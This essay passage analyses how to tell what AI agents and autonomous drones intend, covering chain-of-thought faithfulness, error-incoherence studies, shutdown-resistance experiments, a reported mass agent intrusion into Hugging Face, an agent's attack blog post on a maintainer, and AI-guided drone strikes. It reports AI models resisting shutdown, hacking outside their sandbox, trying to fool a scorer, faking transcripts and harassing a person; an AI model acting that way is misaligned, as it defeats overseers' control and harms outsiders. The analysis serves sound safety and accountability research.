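Anscombe's distinction between predicting and intending is hard to apply to a language model, because developers first train it to predict text. "Rabbit" features at the line break of a couplet could be an expectation about how the poem continues if the model is reading someone else's couplet, but when the model is writing the couplet, the same features help produce the continuation they predict. Williams raises the related problem that a model produces no words while it processes a prompt, so a state that forms then may only represent the text and not yet direct anything.

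Williams also distinguishes between what a state does and what it is *for*. A heart makes a noise and pumps blood, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, the rhyme features may have survived training because they helped the model predict other people's poems, in which case their influence on its own writing is a side effect. Training that rewards a model for the text it produces could give them the function of directing that text. He concludes that some language models may have states with this function, while others have states that direct the text only as a side effect.

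Williams finds fairly strong evidence for distality, abstraction and planning. Commitment is the weakest point. At the line break, features for "rabbit" and for other possible endings, such as "habit", are active together, and all of them influence what follows. As an illustration, Williams says that if the model wrote the line ten times, it might end on "rabbit" only seven times. An intention would have settled on one ending. He suspects that the problem lies deep in the design of these networks, which always have many features active at once.

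The variation between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't show that any single run stays undecided. Software draws each word and feeds it back to the model as input for the next. Once the line reads "His hunger was like a starving", "habit" hardly fits, so the run has more or less settled on an animal. The text already on the page partly settled this, working like an agent's to-do list. Whether this counts as the model's own commitment depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Researchers could learn more by tracking the rival features through a single line and noting when they fade.

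Interventions elsewhere in the text fail perhaps because later steps get the rhyme from the line break, so a change made elsewhere leaves that information intact. This explanation assumes less than the idea that the model settles on a rhyme at the line break and can't be shifted from it afterwards. The couplet also can't test whether a commitment lasts, since nothing in the middle of the line gives a reason to reconsider.

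Williams is less cautious about art. In a paper summarised on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, he and five colleagues argue that all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art may occur in at least some generative models. This is consistent with his mixed verdict, since an artist's intention for a line of verse needn't last long.

### From rhymes to goals

Ending a line with "rabbit" is very different from planning to mislead a supplier. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a task closer to an agent's ordinary work, in which a language model has to find its way across a two-dimensional grid to a goal. They compare the model's moves with the best possible ones on grids of different sizes and with different obstacles, and also examine its internal representations.

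The combination helps with the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, that the same behaviour fits many pairs of goals and levels of skill. Suppose the agent turns left when the goal is on the right. It may be heading somewhere else, or it may have the goal in the wrong place. Using a check that Millière and Buckner describe for this kind of error, researchers could see whether the agent's internal state puts the goal on the left, correct it if so, and run the agent again. If it now turned right, it had probably been trying to reach the goal all along but had the location wrong.

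*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers should study a model's behaviour before its internal states. It objects to the common method of listing the jobs that beliefs, desires and intentions each do, then searching a model for a state that does exactly one of them. The rhyme features illustrate the difficulty with this method, because a state that helps to predict a line in one setting and to produce it in another does more than one of them. Studying behaviour first would at least establish that there is a persistent aim to explain before anyone looks for its cause.

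### What the written reasoning leaves out

Reading an agent's reasoning trace would make its purpose much easier to learn. If the laptop agent had written "an invented rival offer should bring the price down" before contacting the supplier, most people would want little further evidence of what it intended. Traces do affect what models can achieve. Millière and Buckner note that writing out steps lets a model solve problems that it can't solve in a single pass through the network.

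But a trace can help without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. Someone who works out a proof on paper uses each line to get the next, but Millière and Buckner report evidence that the logical validity of a model's trace can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is correct. Some models performed better after training on invalid or nonsensical traces.

Researchers can test for omissions by planting a cause and checking whether it appears in the model's reasoning trace. Suppose the answer to every worked example in a prompt is (A), and the model then answers (A) to a question whose correct answer is (C). A complete trace would include the pattern. Turpin and colleagues (2023), quoted in *What's the plan?*, found that models biased towards wrong answers frequently wrote reasoning that justified those answers. *What's the plan?* adds that Chen and colleagues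 found the same in newer reasoning models in 2025.

A researcher should calculate the omission rate only from cases in which the planted cause changed the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pattern changes 40 answers out of 100 and the trace mentions it in 10 of those 40. The omission rate is then 75%. The other 60 cases are excluded because the pattern had no effect for the trace to report. The rate also applies only to that kind of cause, since a model whose traces omit a pattern in its examples might still mention an instruction from its user.

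*What's the plan?* points out that to write a justification for the suggested answer, a model must already have been using that answer before it wrote the first step. An unfaithful trace is therefore some evidence that the model was heading for a particular answer from the start, even though it is poor evidence of its purpose.

A model might have some access to its own states even if its traces are unreliable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers injected a known concept into a model's internal state and then asked the model about it. In certain scenarios the model noticed the injection and named the concept. Models also showed some ability to recall their earlier internal states and tell them apart from text they had been given. These results bear on the argument from practical knowledge, because an agent with such abilities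 isn't always in the position of an outsider reading the log. However, the models succeeded only some of the time, and people usually know what they are doing without an experimenter arranging the conditions.

### Steady aims and scattered errors

An intention should also persist. The agent in Gervais and Nay's trials kept its goal through every obstacle, but it had been given that goal. People who worry about AI often fear that a system will consistently pursue a goal it was not given. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of this in the errors models make when they attempt the same task many times.

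They split the error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Imagine two drones that always land 3 metres from the target, so each has a squared error of 9. The first always lands to the east. Its average landing point is 3 metres off, so all of its squared error is bias. The second lands to the east half the time and to the west half the time. Its average landing point is on target, so all of its squared error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance the error-incoherence, which is 0 for the first drone and 1 for the second.

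They measured this in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software and questions about AI safety. In every setting, errors became more incoherent, or answers more varied, as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so difficulty could explain the result. The researchers therefore also compared long and short attempts at the *same* question. The longer ones were clearly more incoherent, although about equally accurate. The incoherence could still come from the question rather than the model, because on some questions a long argument can make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one can.

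Larger models weren't consistently steadier. Within the Qwen3 family, errors on easy questions became more coherent as the models grew, while errors on the hardest questions stayed as incoherent or became more so, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the larger networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to keep up a long, coherent series of actions, which in the terms used here would mean acquiring a goal before the ability to stick to it.

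Averaging several attempts reduces the variance. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32. A chatbot can average repeated answers to a question, but an agent can't do the same with actions such as emailing a supplier.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on long, complex tasks will tend to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* replies that a large *share* of variance is not reassuring, because the total error may still be tiny. If the variance is 0.001 and the bias 0.000001, almost all of the error is variance, but the model could still pursue a goal extremely well. The same measure would rate a rock as perfectly coherent. The critique adds that Hägele and colleagues’ paper largely excludes, by assumption, models that deliberately deceive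 their testers.

The coding results show what the measure can and can't detect. Hägele and colleagues score each repair by which of a set of automatic tests it passes. If a model passes test $i$ in a share $p_i$ of its attempts, its squared bias on that test is $(1-p_i)^2$ and its variance is $p_i(1-p_i)$. These add up to $1-p_i$, so

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

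A model that always passes one of two tests and never passes the other has an incoherence score of 0, while a model that passes each test half the time scores 0.5, though both pass half the time overall. High incoherence therefore means the model fails at things it sometimes gets right, which is hard to explain as pursuit of a different goal. Low incoherence is ambiguous, because a test that a model never passes may be too difficult for it.

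High incoherence also gives little reason to doubt that an agent was pursuing its assigned goal. An archer with shaky hands scatters arrows all round the bullseye, but she is still clearly aiming at it. These results are better evidence against the idea that the agent's mistakes served a hidden plan, at least for 2025 models on tasks with a correct answer. Hägele and colleagues warn that if developers reward the wrong thing in training, bias could come to dominate as models improve. The CoastRunners boat went wrong in this way because it was rewarded for points rather than for finishing.

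### What would change people's minds

Suppose an agent is arranging a trip and picks a train on Thursday. Researchers find the internal state that corresponds to this choice and change it to Friday. They keep dates out of the agent's written notes so that the notes can't explain its later behaviour. If the state only biases the next few words, the agent might write "Friday" once and then book a hotel for Thursday. If it works like an intention, the agent should book the hotel for Friday, turn down a dinner that clashes with the journey, and continue with the Friday plan after an unrelated interruption. It should also drop the plan if the Friday train is cancelled.

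An agent that did all this reliably over many runs would undermine the claim that nothing in a language model resembles commitment. Sceptics who object on grounds of consciousness or the goal's origin could accept the result and keep their view. If the change never spread beyond the next few steps, or the two dates kept competing until the end, defenders should stop attributing the commitment to the model. They could still attribute it to the whole agent, including its notes, if the notes made the agent behave consistently.

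Researchers could use the same experiment to test the role-play view by having the model start the trip as a cautious travel assistant and finish it as a careless one. If the Friday plan disappeared when the character changed, it would seem to be part of the character. If the plan survived, something other than the character would be keeping it in place.

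## Establishing what an agent was trying to do after it caused harm

After an agent has done harm, investigators can rarely run an experiment as clear-cut as the one with the Thursday and Friday trains. They have to work from whatever instructions, logs and messages survive, and the agent itself may no longer be available. Suppose the drone over the substation has hit a transformer and cut off the town's power. The investigators would have to choose between three explanations.

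| Explanation | In the drone's case | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A person told the agent to do it | Someone entered the transformer as the destination | The instructions themselves, and a different flight when they change |
| The agent adopted it as a means to its task | Cutting the power switched off a radio jammer that was keeping the drone from its customer | The agent stops doing it once the task no longer requires it |
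| Nothing aimed at it | A gust of wind or a failed sensor | The same collision whatever the drone's task |

An agent might also seek an outcome for its own sake, even though nobody asked for it and no task required it. This possibility alarmed people in 2025, when the research group Palisade reported that some language models had resisted being shut down.

### Models that resisted shutdown

Palisade gave each model a list of maths problems and had it run a command to fetch the next one. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. Some models got round the shutdown and carried on answering. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports the results for thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown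 requests, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure, with stricter instructions raising Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. Palisade varied both the wording and the placement of the instructions, so the two accounts may describe different versions of the experiment.

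Nobody told the models to resist, and a model that disables a shutdown script is almost certainly doing so on purpose. But it was unclear whether they resisted to finish the maths or to survive. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to find out in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* by changing the instructions. They ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted a run as compliant only if the model went straight on to the command that would shut it down.

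| Version of the experiment | Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Shutdown message arrives partway through the task | 7% |
| The same, with advance warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority, and the prompt explains how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

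OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

The final version works much like Ward and colleagues' test of guaranteeing an outcome. Once a model has submitted its answers, a shutdown can't stop it from finishing, so it still has a reason to resist only if it was trying to survive. All three models complied, which favours the explanation that earlier resistance was a means of finishing the task.

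Gemini's reasoning traces support the same conclusion, though traces can mislead. When it failed to comply despite the advance warning, it wrote that it had to complete its task or save its progress. In 89% of those cases it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle, so the experiment is a poor guide to what Gemini would do if it took the threat seriously.

The clarified prompt also changed two things at once. Gemini had sometimes stopped without running the command because it thought that was how to accept a shutdown, so some of the apparent resistance was really a misunderstanding. And a perfect score can conceal rare exceptions. If a model resists with probability $r$ in each run, the probability of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs is

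$$(1-r)^{1000}$$

which is still about 5% when $r$ is 0.003.

A reader commenting on the post objected that clear instructions might outweigh a model's reasons for avoiding shutdown. The reader worried that models work out for themselves that staying switched on is useful for almost any task. Someone defending the post replied that the results don't require a general tendency towards self-preservation, only a job that the shutdown would interrupt. Both sides treat resistance as a means to an end, but they disagree about how widely models will come to use it, and an experiment with one kind of task can't settle that. Google DeepMind accepts that the models may have a mild preference for survival, and Thorstad points out that nothing in Palisade's task would have caused significant harm.

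Google DeepMind classes the behaviour as a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends the harm. This describes the user accurately, but Gemini acted deliberately when it tried to rename the shutdown script, even if it intended no harm.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure its models' hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. At first the motive seemed clearly to be theft. OpenAI reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

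After six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt judged instead that the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

They argue in part that many of the agents had little use for stolen solutions. Each agent had to attack a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the assigned flaw. Within hours the agents had found another way to produce the strings, but they thought an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a string obtained by the wrong method. So they wanted to know how the scorer worked and how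 to fool it.

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer read the records. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in their strings. An investigator who assumed the agents knew this would have found the intrusion senseless. What the agents intended depended on what they believed, as it did for Louis, who ran over his uncle without knowing it.

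The judgement also rests on the agents' reasoning traces. The investigators had AI analysts label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several labels.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
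| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have had both of the most common labels, so the claim about what they were "mainly" trying to do depends on a further step, in which an AI analyst picked each agent's primary motive. It chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues say these two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that they had no time to check the labels carefully. The analyst was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the intrusion. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

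One leading agent's behaviour is better evidence that the attack was a means to an end. This agent, which had sent out hundreds of assignments, hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in its own test. When the agents it sent to look found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack.

The original instructions allowed the agents to use only the intended flaw, and nothing suggests that a person ordered the intrusion. But agents did give one another orders, and some may have treated these as instructions because OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents in certain cases.

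The agents broke into Hugging Face on purpose, as a step towards solving their tests. Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and one explained why it would carry on anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it." OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the tests, but that word better describes the failure of an OpenAI server on 4 July, after an earlier group of agents overloaded it with traffic.

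Earlier episodes in the same report support this reading. In May, an agent that couldn't reach the files it needed for a spreadsheet task tried to get around the block on internet access. A few days later, another agent that was missing a file of protein data left a note asking other agents to upload it. Neither task was a hacking test, so their shared response to a blocked task is hard to attribute to a peculiarity of ExploitGym.

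The investigators couldn't run the kind of test that the DeepMind team had used, because OpenAI didn't make available the internal research model that powered about 95% of the agents. Nobody outside the company could therefore check whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had known how the scoring worked. The investigation's agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. The agents had tampered with the evidence by faking records of commands in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The investigators found only small trials, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but they could have missed subtler fakes.

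### Seven hundred agents and one plan

People running for the same train all intend to catch it, but they have no joint plan if each would happily take the last seat. Bratman's account of individual commitment suggests that members of a group with a joint plan should also fit their individual plans together, avoid actions that would spoil the common plan, and stick to it even when that puts them at a disadvantage.

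At times the agents divided up the work and used the words "HOLD" and "VETO" to avoid interfering with one another. One agent noticed that a shared file had vanished. The only teammate who was supposed to write that file wasn't answering, so the agent looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The teammate later thanked it. Another agent asked the group whether it could email a real person for access to some data, but dropped the idea when a teammate vetoed it as manipulation of an outsider.

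Some agents also gave up their own chances of success. One promised to run an experiment that would probably make it fail its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. It apparently went ahead after another agent urged it to keep its promise. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget, so the plan could continue without it.

There is also contrary evidence. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, and many agents ignored requests to hold. Agents that volunteered for sacrifice often gave up little, because they tended to believe that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Nearly all the agents ran on one model, so they might behave alike without agreeing on anything. Only 21 of the 100 labelled agents joined partly to help others.

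It is reasonable to ascribe a shared intention to the smaller teams, whose members had roles and adjusted to one another. The case is weaker for all 700 agents. Most of them wanted to fool the scorer and knew that others did too, but many could have joined to improve their own score. The difference affects how to stop such a group, because agents that merely have the same aim will carry on if someone removes their leaders, whereas a joint plan may collapse. Activity fell sharply after the main coordinators stopped running early on 12 July, but many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, so the loss of the coordinators may not have caused the fall.

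### A Medicare portal and an angry blog post

A single agent's unexpected destination can suggest a motive it never had. An OpenAI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but entry alone doesn't show that it was after patients' records. A user may have sent it there, it may have needed a document for another task, or it may have followed a link without recognising whose site it was. The agent's instructions would show whether someone sent it. To test whether it went there for a document, an investigator could supply the document and run the task again. If the agent still went to the portal, the visit would need a different explanation.

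Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, had to guess at an agent's purpose while he was its target. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun offered a small improvement to the code. Shambaugh turned it down because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The account responded with a link to a blog post that attacked Shambaugh for prejudice (Willison, 2026). It belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on its own through online accounts.

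Shambaugh wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog) that the agent had acted autonomously and was trying to shame him into accepting its code. A commenter on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) replied that nobody could know it was autonomous without seeing the prompt.

The operator then came forward anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to open-source software on its own. He said he had not commissioned the post or read it before it appeared, and he apologised. His account is evidence against the explanation that someone told the agent to attack, but he is the person with the most reason to deny having done so.

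If the operator is telling the truth, the agent may have published the post to get its code accepted. The timing, straight after the rejection, fits that explanation, but it fits retaliation equally well, as well as a model continuing a familiar story about an outsider and a gatekeeper. A rerun in which a different maintainer accepted the code right after Shambaugh's refusal would help test the first explanation, because an agent that wanted only to get its code accepted would then have no reason to publish.

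Nobody is likely to run that test. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent did. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that he has since deleted the machines the agent ran on.

### Who was speaking on Moltbook

OpenClaw also powered many of the agents on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) investigated how much of this came from people.

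Li's method relies on timing. An OpenClaw agent wakes on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and decides whether to post. A person who tells it to post immediately breaks the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their average:

$$\text{CoV} = \frac{s}{\bar{x}}$$

If the gaps between an agent's posts are 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5 hours, its score is about 0.09. If they are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, the average is still 4 hours but the score is 1.3. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

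Li also traced six themes that had attracted worldwide attention and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three, including Crustafarianism and the talk of consciousness, began with agents that posted irregularly. The phrase "my human" came from the platform's suggestions about what to post. The agent that began the anti-human manifestos had a middling score, but such posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% of the total after a 44-hour shutdown of the site. Li infers from this drop that people had been keeping them going.

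The shutdown was also Li's main check on the method. Every agent had to log in again afterwards, and 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, presumably because their owners were at the keyboard. But Li explains a rise in *regular* posting over the next few days by saying that scheduled agents needed no manual help to return. This is hard to reconcile with every agent having to log in again, which makes the check less convincing.

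Timing also shows only when a person intervened, and people can direct an agent for weeks without intervening. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the files in which owners set out a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and rules for posting. An agent instructed in its file to despise humanity could publish a manifesto every four hours and still count as autonomous on Li's measure. Users interviewed for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) mostly said they chose an agent's material, direction and limits and left individual posts to the agent. One user's agent said of this arrangement, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine", although its owner's settings may have shaped that answer too.

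Whether a person told an agent to do something is a matter of degree. If an operator instructs an agent to stand up for itself when maintainers treat it unfairly, and the agent then publishes an attack on one of them, the operator didn't order the attack but did make something like it more likely. In a case like Shambaugh's, investigators therefore need the agent's standing instructions as well as its latest prompt.

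### Whom to warn, what to repair and whom to trust

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and told Hugging Face that day. The agents seem to have attacked as a means of passing a test, so the people who most needed a warning were those running similar agents on similar tests. If a person had directed the attack, the urgent warning would have been to that person's other likely targets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their own models hacked real systems during testing.

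The right fix also depends on why the agents acted as they did. On 27 June an alarm led OpenAI's staff to agents using a server as a message board, and the staff decided to let the test continue. After the server failed on 4 July, they closed the weakness the agents had used, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents got out through a different weakness. Fixing the server was sensible, but the agents still had the same impossible tasks and reasons to look for a way out. OpenAI now plans changes to training and monitoring as well as security. For the models that resisted shutdown, a clearer prompt was enough to fix the problem, at least in that experiment.

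Blame is harder to assign when the evidence is gone. Whatever the courts decide about liability, people will judge the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh differently if he ordered the attack than if he only failed to supervise the agent. Shambaugh's later post, as copied on Longterm Wiki, says the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why. If he had read the agent's post by then, the fact that he didn't intend the attack at the start excuses much less of what followed.

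Investigators would do better with records that agents can't alter, the agent's full instructions, and a preserved copy of the model to rerun. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a draft European code called for root cause analysis after serious incidents, but that the EU hadn't yet described how to do this. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings.

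Strangers who meet an agent have none of these records. Shambaugh could see an account name and some code, but had no way to find out who ran the agent or what they had told it to do. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had a similar problem with one another, because anyone on the message board could post under any name. After one agent impersonated another by mistake, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys that let others check the signatures. Such signatures could let a maintainer like Shambaugh check that two messages came from the same agent, but he would still have to judge from its behaviour what the agent wanted.

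## Reading the intent of drones and assigning responsibility for their strikes

An air-defence officer who sees an unknown drone on radar has even less information than Shambaugh had. The drone has no account name or published code, and the officer may have only a minute or two to decide whether to shoot it down. If it hits something, investigators will have more time, but they may struggle to say who intended what when software picked the target.

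### From a flight path to a destination

Radar gives a drone's position every few seconds, always with some error. Tracking software smooths these readings into a path and compares the path with a list of places the drone might be going. A common approach assumes that the drone prefers a short journey. For each possible destination $G$, the software works out $\Delta_G$, the distance that the drone has wasted so far if it is heading there. Bayes' rule then gives

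$$P(G \mid \text{path}) = \frac{P(G)\,e^{-\beta \Delta_G}}{\sum_i P(G_i)\,e^{-\beta \Delta_{G_i}}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the drone avoids wasting distance.

Suppose the officer thinks at first that an airbase and a fuel depot are equally likely targets. The drone has wasted 0.2 km if it is going to the airbase and 1.5 km if it is going to the depot. If $\beta$ is 2 per kilometre, the probability that it is going to the airbase is 0.93. If the drone's route planner gives less weight to distance, so that $\beta$ is 0.5, the same path gives a probability of only 0.66. The officer has to guess $\beta$, just as the guard at the substation had to guess how delivery drones plan their routes.

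The officer will get a confident wrong answer if the real destination isn't on the list, and no useful answer while two possible targets lie in the same direction. Even correctly identifying the destination doesn't establish the drone's purpose. A drone heading for the airbase may be going to bomb it, photograph it or draw fire away from other drones.

An enemy who knows how the software works can also plan a route that defeats it. Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021) ask in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams* how designers can make a machine's behaviour display, conceal or misrepresent its objectives. In the example, a drone could conceal its destination by flying between the airbase and the depot so that $\Delta$ is the same for both. The probability of each stays at 0.5 for as long as the drone can keep the two values equal.

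People on a drone's own side need to be able to predict what it will do. Cappuccio and colleagues describe a project to build combat drones that fly in formation with crewed fighters, whose pilots would have to anticipate the drones' next moves very quickly. They expect soldiers to do this partly through anthropomorphism, interpreting a machine's movements as if a person with goals had made them, and they want designers to make those movements look purposeful. People readily saw goals in Heider and Simmel's moving triangles, which had none. Designers also have to consider that the enemy may be able to interpret the same movements.

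### Hostile intent

Rules of engagement set out when soldiers may use force. American rules allow them to defend themselves against a hostile act, meaning an attack, or hostile intent, meaning the threat of an imminent attack. An officer judges hostile intent from such things as an aircraft's course, speed and height, and how it responds to a warning, and does not have to prove a state of mind.

Warnings are much less useful with drones than with piloted aircraft. A lost pilot would usually answer a radio call, so silence suggests hostility, but a drone without a voice radio is silent whatever its purpose, so its silence is not evidence of its intent.

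A drone's course may not match what anyone currently intends. An operator may launch a drone at a bridge, then change her mind but be unable to call it back because the enemy is jamming the link. Jamming or a fault can also send a drone somewhere nobody meant it to go. When software chooses the target, a drone may be about to attack the officer's position even though no person has decided to attack it.

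None of this has to stop the officer from firing, because the case for self-defence depends on the danger, and an armed drone about to hit a barracks is just as dangerous if its steering has failed. Intention matters much more afterwards, when a government decides whether to retaliate, because retaliating for a navigation fault could start a war.

### Twenty drones over Poland

In September 2025, Poland had to judge whether drones had entered its airspace deliberately. About twenty crossed the border on the night of 9 September, during a Russian attack on Ukraine, and Polish and allied aircraft shot down several of them. Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk called the incursion a large-scale provocation. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland. Belarus, which some of the drones had crossed, said that jamming had sent drones off course, and US President Donald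 Trump suggested that the incursion might have been a mistake. Polish ministers replied that so many drones could not have strayed by accident.

The number of drones that entered Poland is good evidence only against the possibility that each strayed independently. Suppose Russia launched 400 drones that night and each had an independent 0.5% chance of straying into Poland. On average two would do so, and the chance of 19 or more would be less than one in a trillion. But jamming can affect every drone in an area at once, and if one jammer can send a whole group off course, a single accident could explain why they all entered Poland.

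Flight plans recovered from the wreckage would be better evidence. If the plans included points in Poland, someone probably put them there, though investigators would still have to work out whether the aim was to test Polish defences or to approach Ukraine from an unexpected direction. If the plans included only Ukrainian targets near the border, the crossing was probably an accident, but whoever chose the routes may have known the risk and not cared. A government can exploit this uncertainty by sending drones over a border on purpose and blaming jamming.

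### Uncrewed aircraft in war games

Researchers have studied whether such incidents are likely to escalate by using war games, in which people play leaders or commanders in an invented crisis. In *Wargame of Drones*, Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) found that players escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. This is encouraging for cases like Poland's, where aircraft shot down drones.

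*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also tried to signal resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems. An opponent can't see a software setting from outside, so they could easily miss such a signal or mistake it for preparation for an attack.

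These results are compatible. An aircraft's loss is easier to accept when it has no crew, and removing people from the decision to fire also removes a pause in which someone might notice a mistake. A drone that chooses its own targets has both effects. Neither study is strong evidence about how real leaders would behave, because players know that nobody will die.

### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

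On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone came down towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. It failed to get round a neighbouring building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. According to Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation (*NYT*, 2026), people had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software was supposed to choose what to hit, probably propane tanks.

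The drone was one of about six flying together without transmitting radio signals, and it had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a missing antenna alone would not prove that the drone chose its target, because it could have been following a fixed route. The better evidence came from the drone's unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer, which Ukrainian specialists said held pictures of the terrain that the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing what kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack.

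Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, reporters did photograph the minicomputers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that it had made them. But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Times that if the findings hold, this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

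Rzeczpospolita quotes two Ukrainians who described the drone differently. The city's air-defence commander said that machines were now making the decision to strike, while an expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute called the drone a pre-programmed tool, trained in virtual reality to track particular objects. Both could be right. The software was meant to pick one object out of several, but an engineer could probably predict its choice by asking which object looked most like a propane tank, just as one could predict what the simpler version of Spitenik, the fictional assassin drone, would do.

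| Part of the attack | The people who sent the drone | The software |
|---|---|---|
| Flying to the petrol station | Intended it | Kept the drone on course |
| Hitting propane tanks | Apparently intended it, since the drone had software trained to attack them | Was supposed to pick the tank |
| Hitting the building | Almost certainly did not intend it | Failed to steer round it |
| Killing three people | May have wanted it, expected it or only risked it | Does not seem to have been looking for people |

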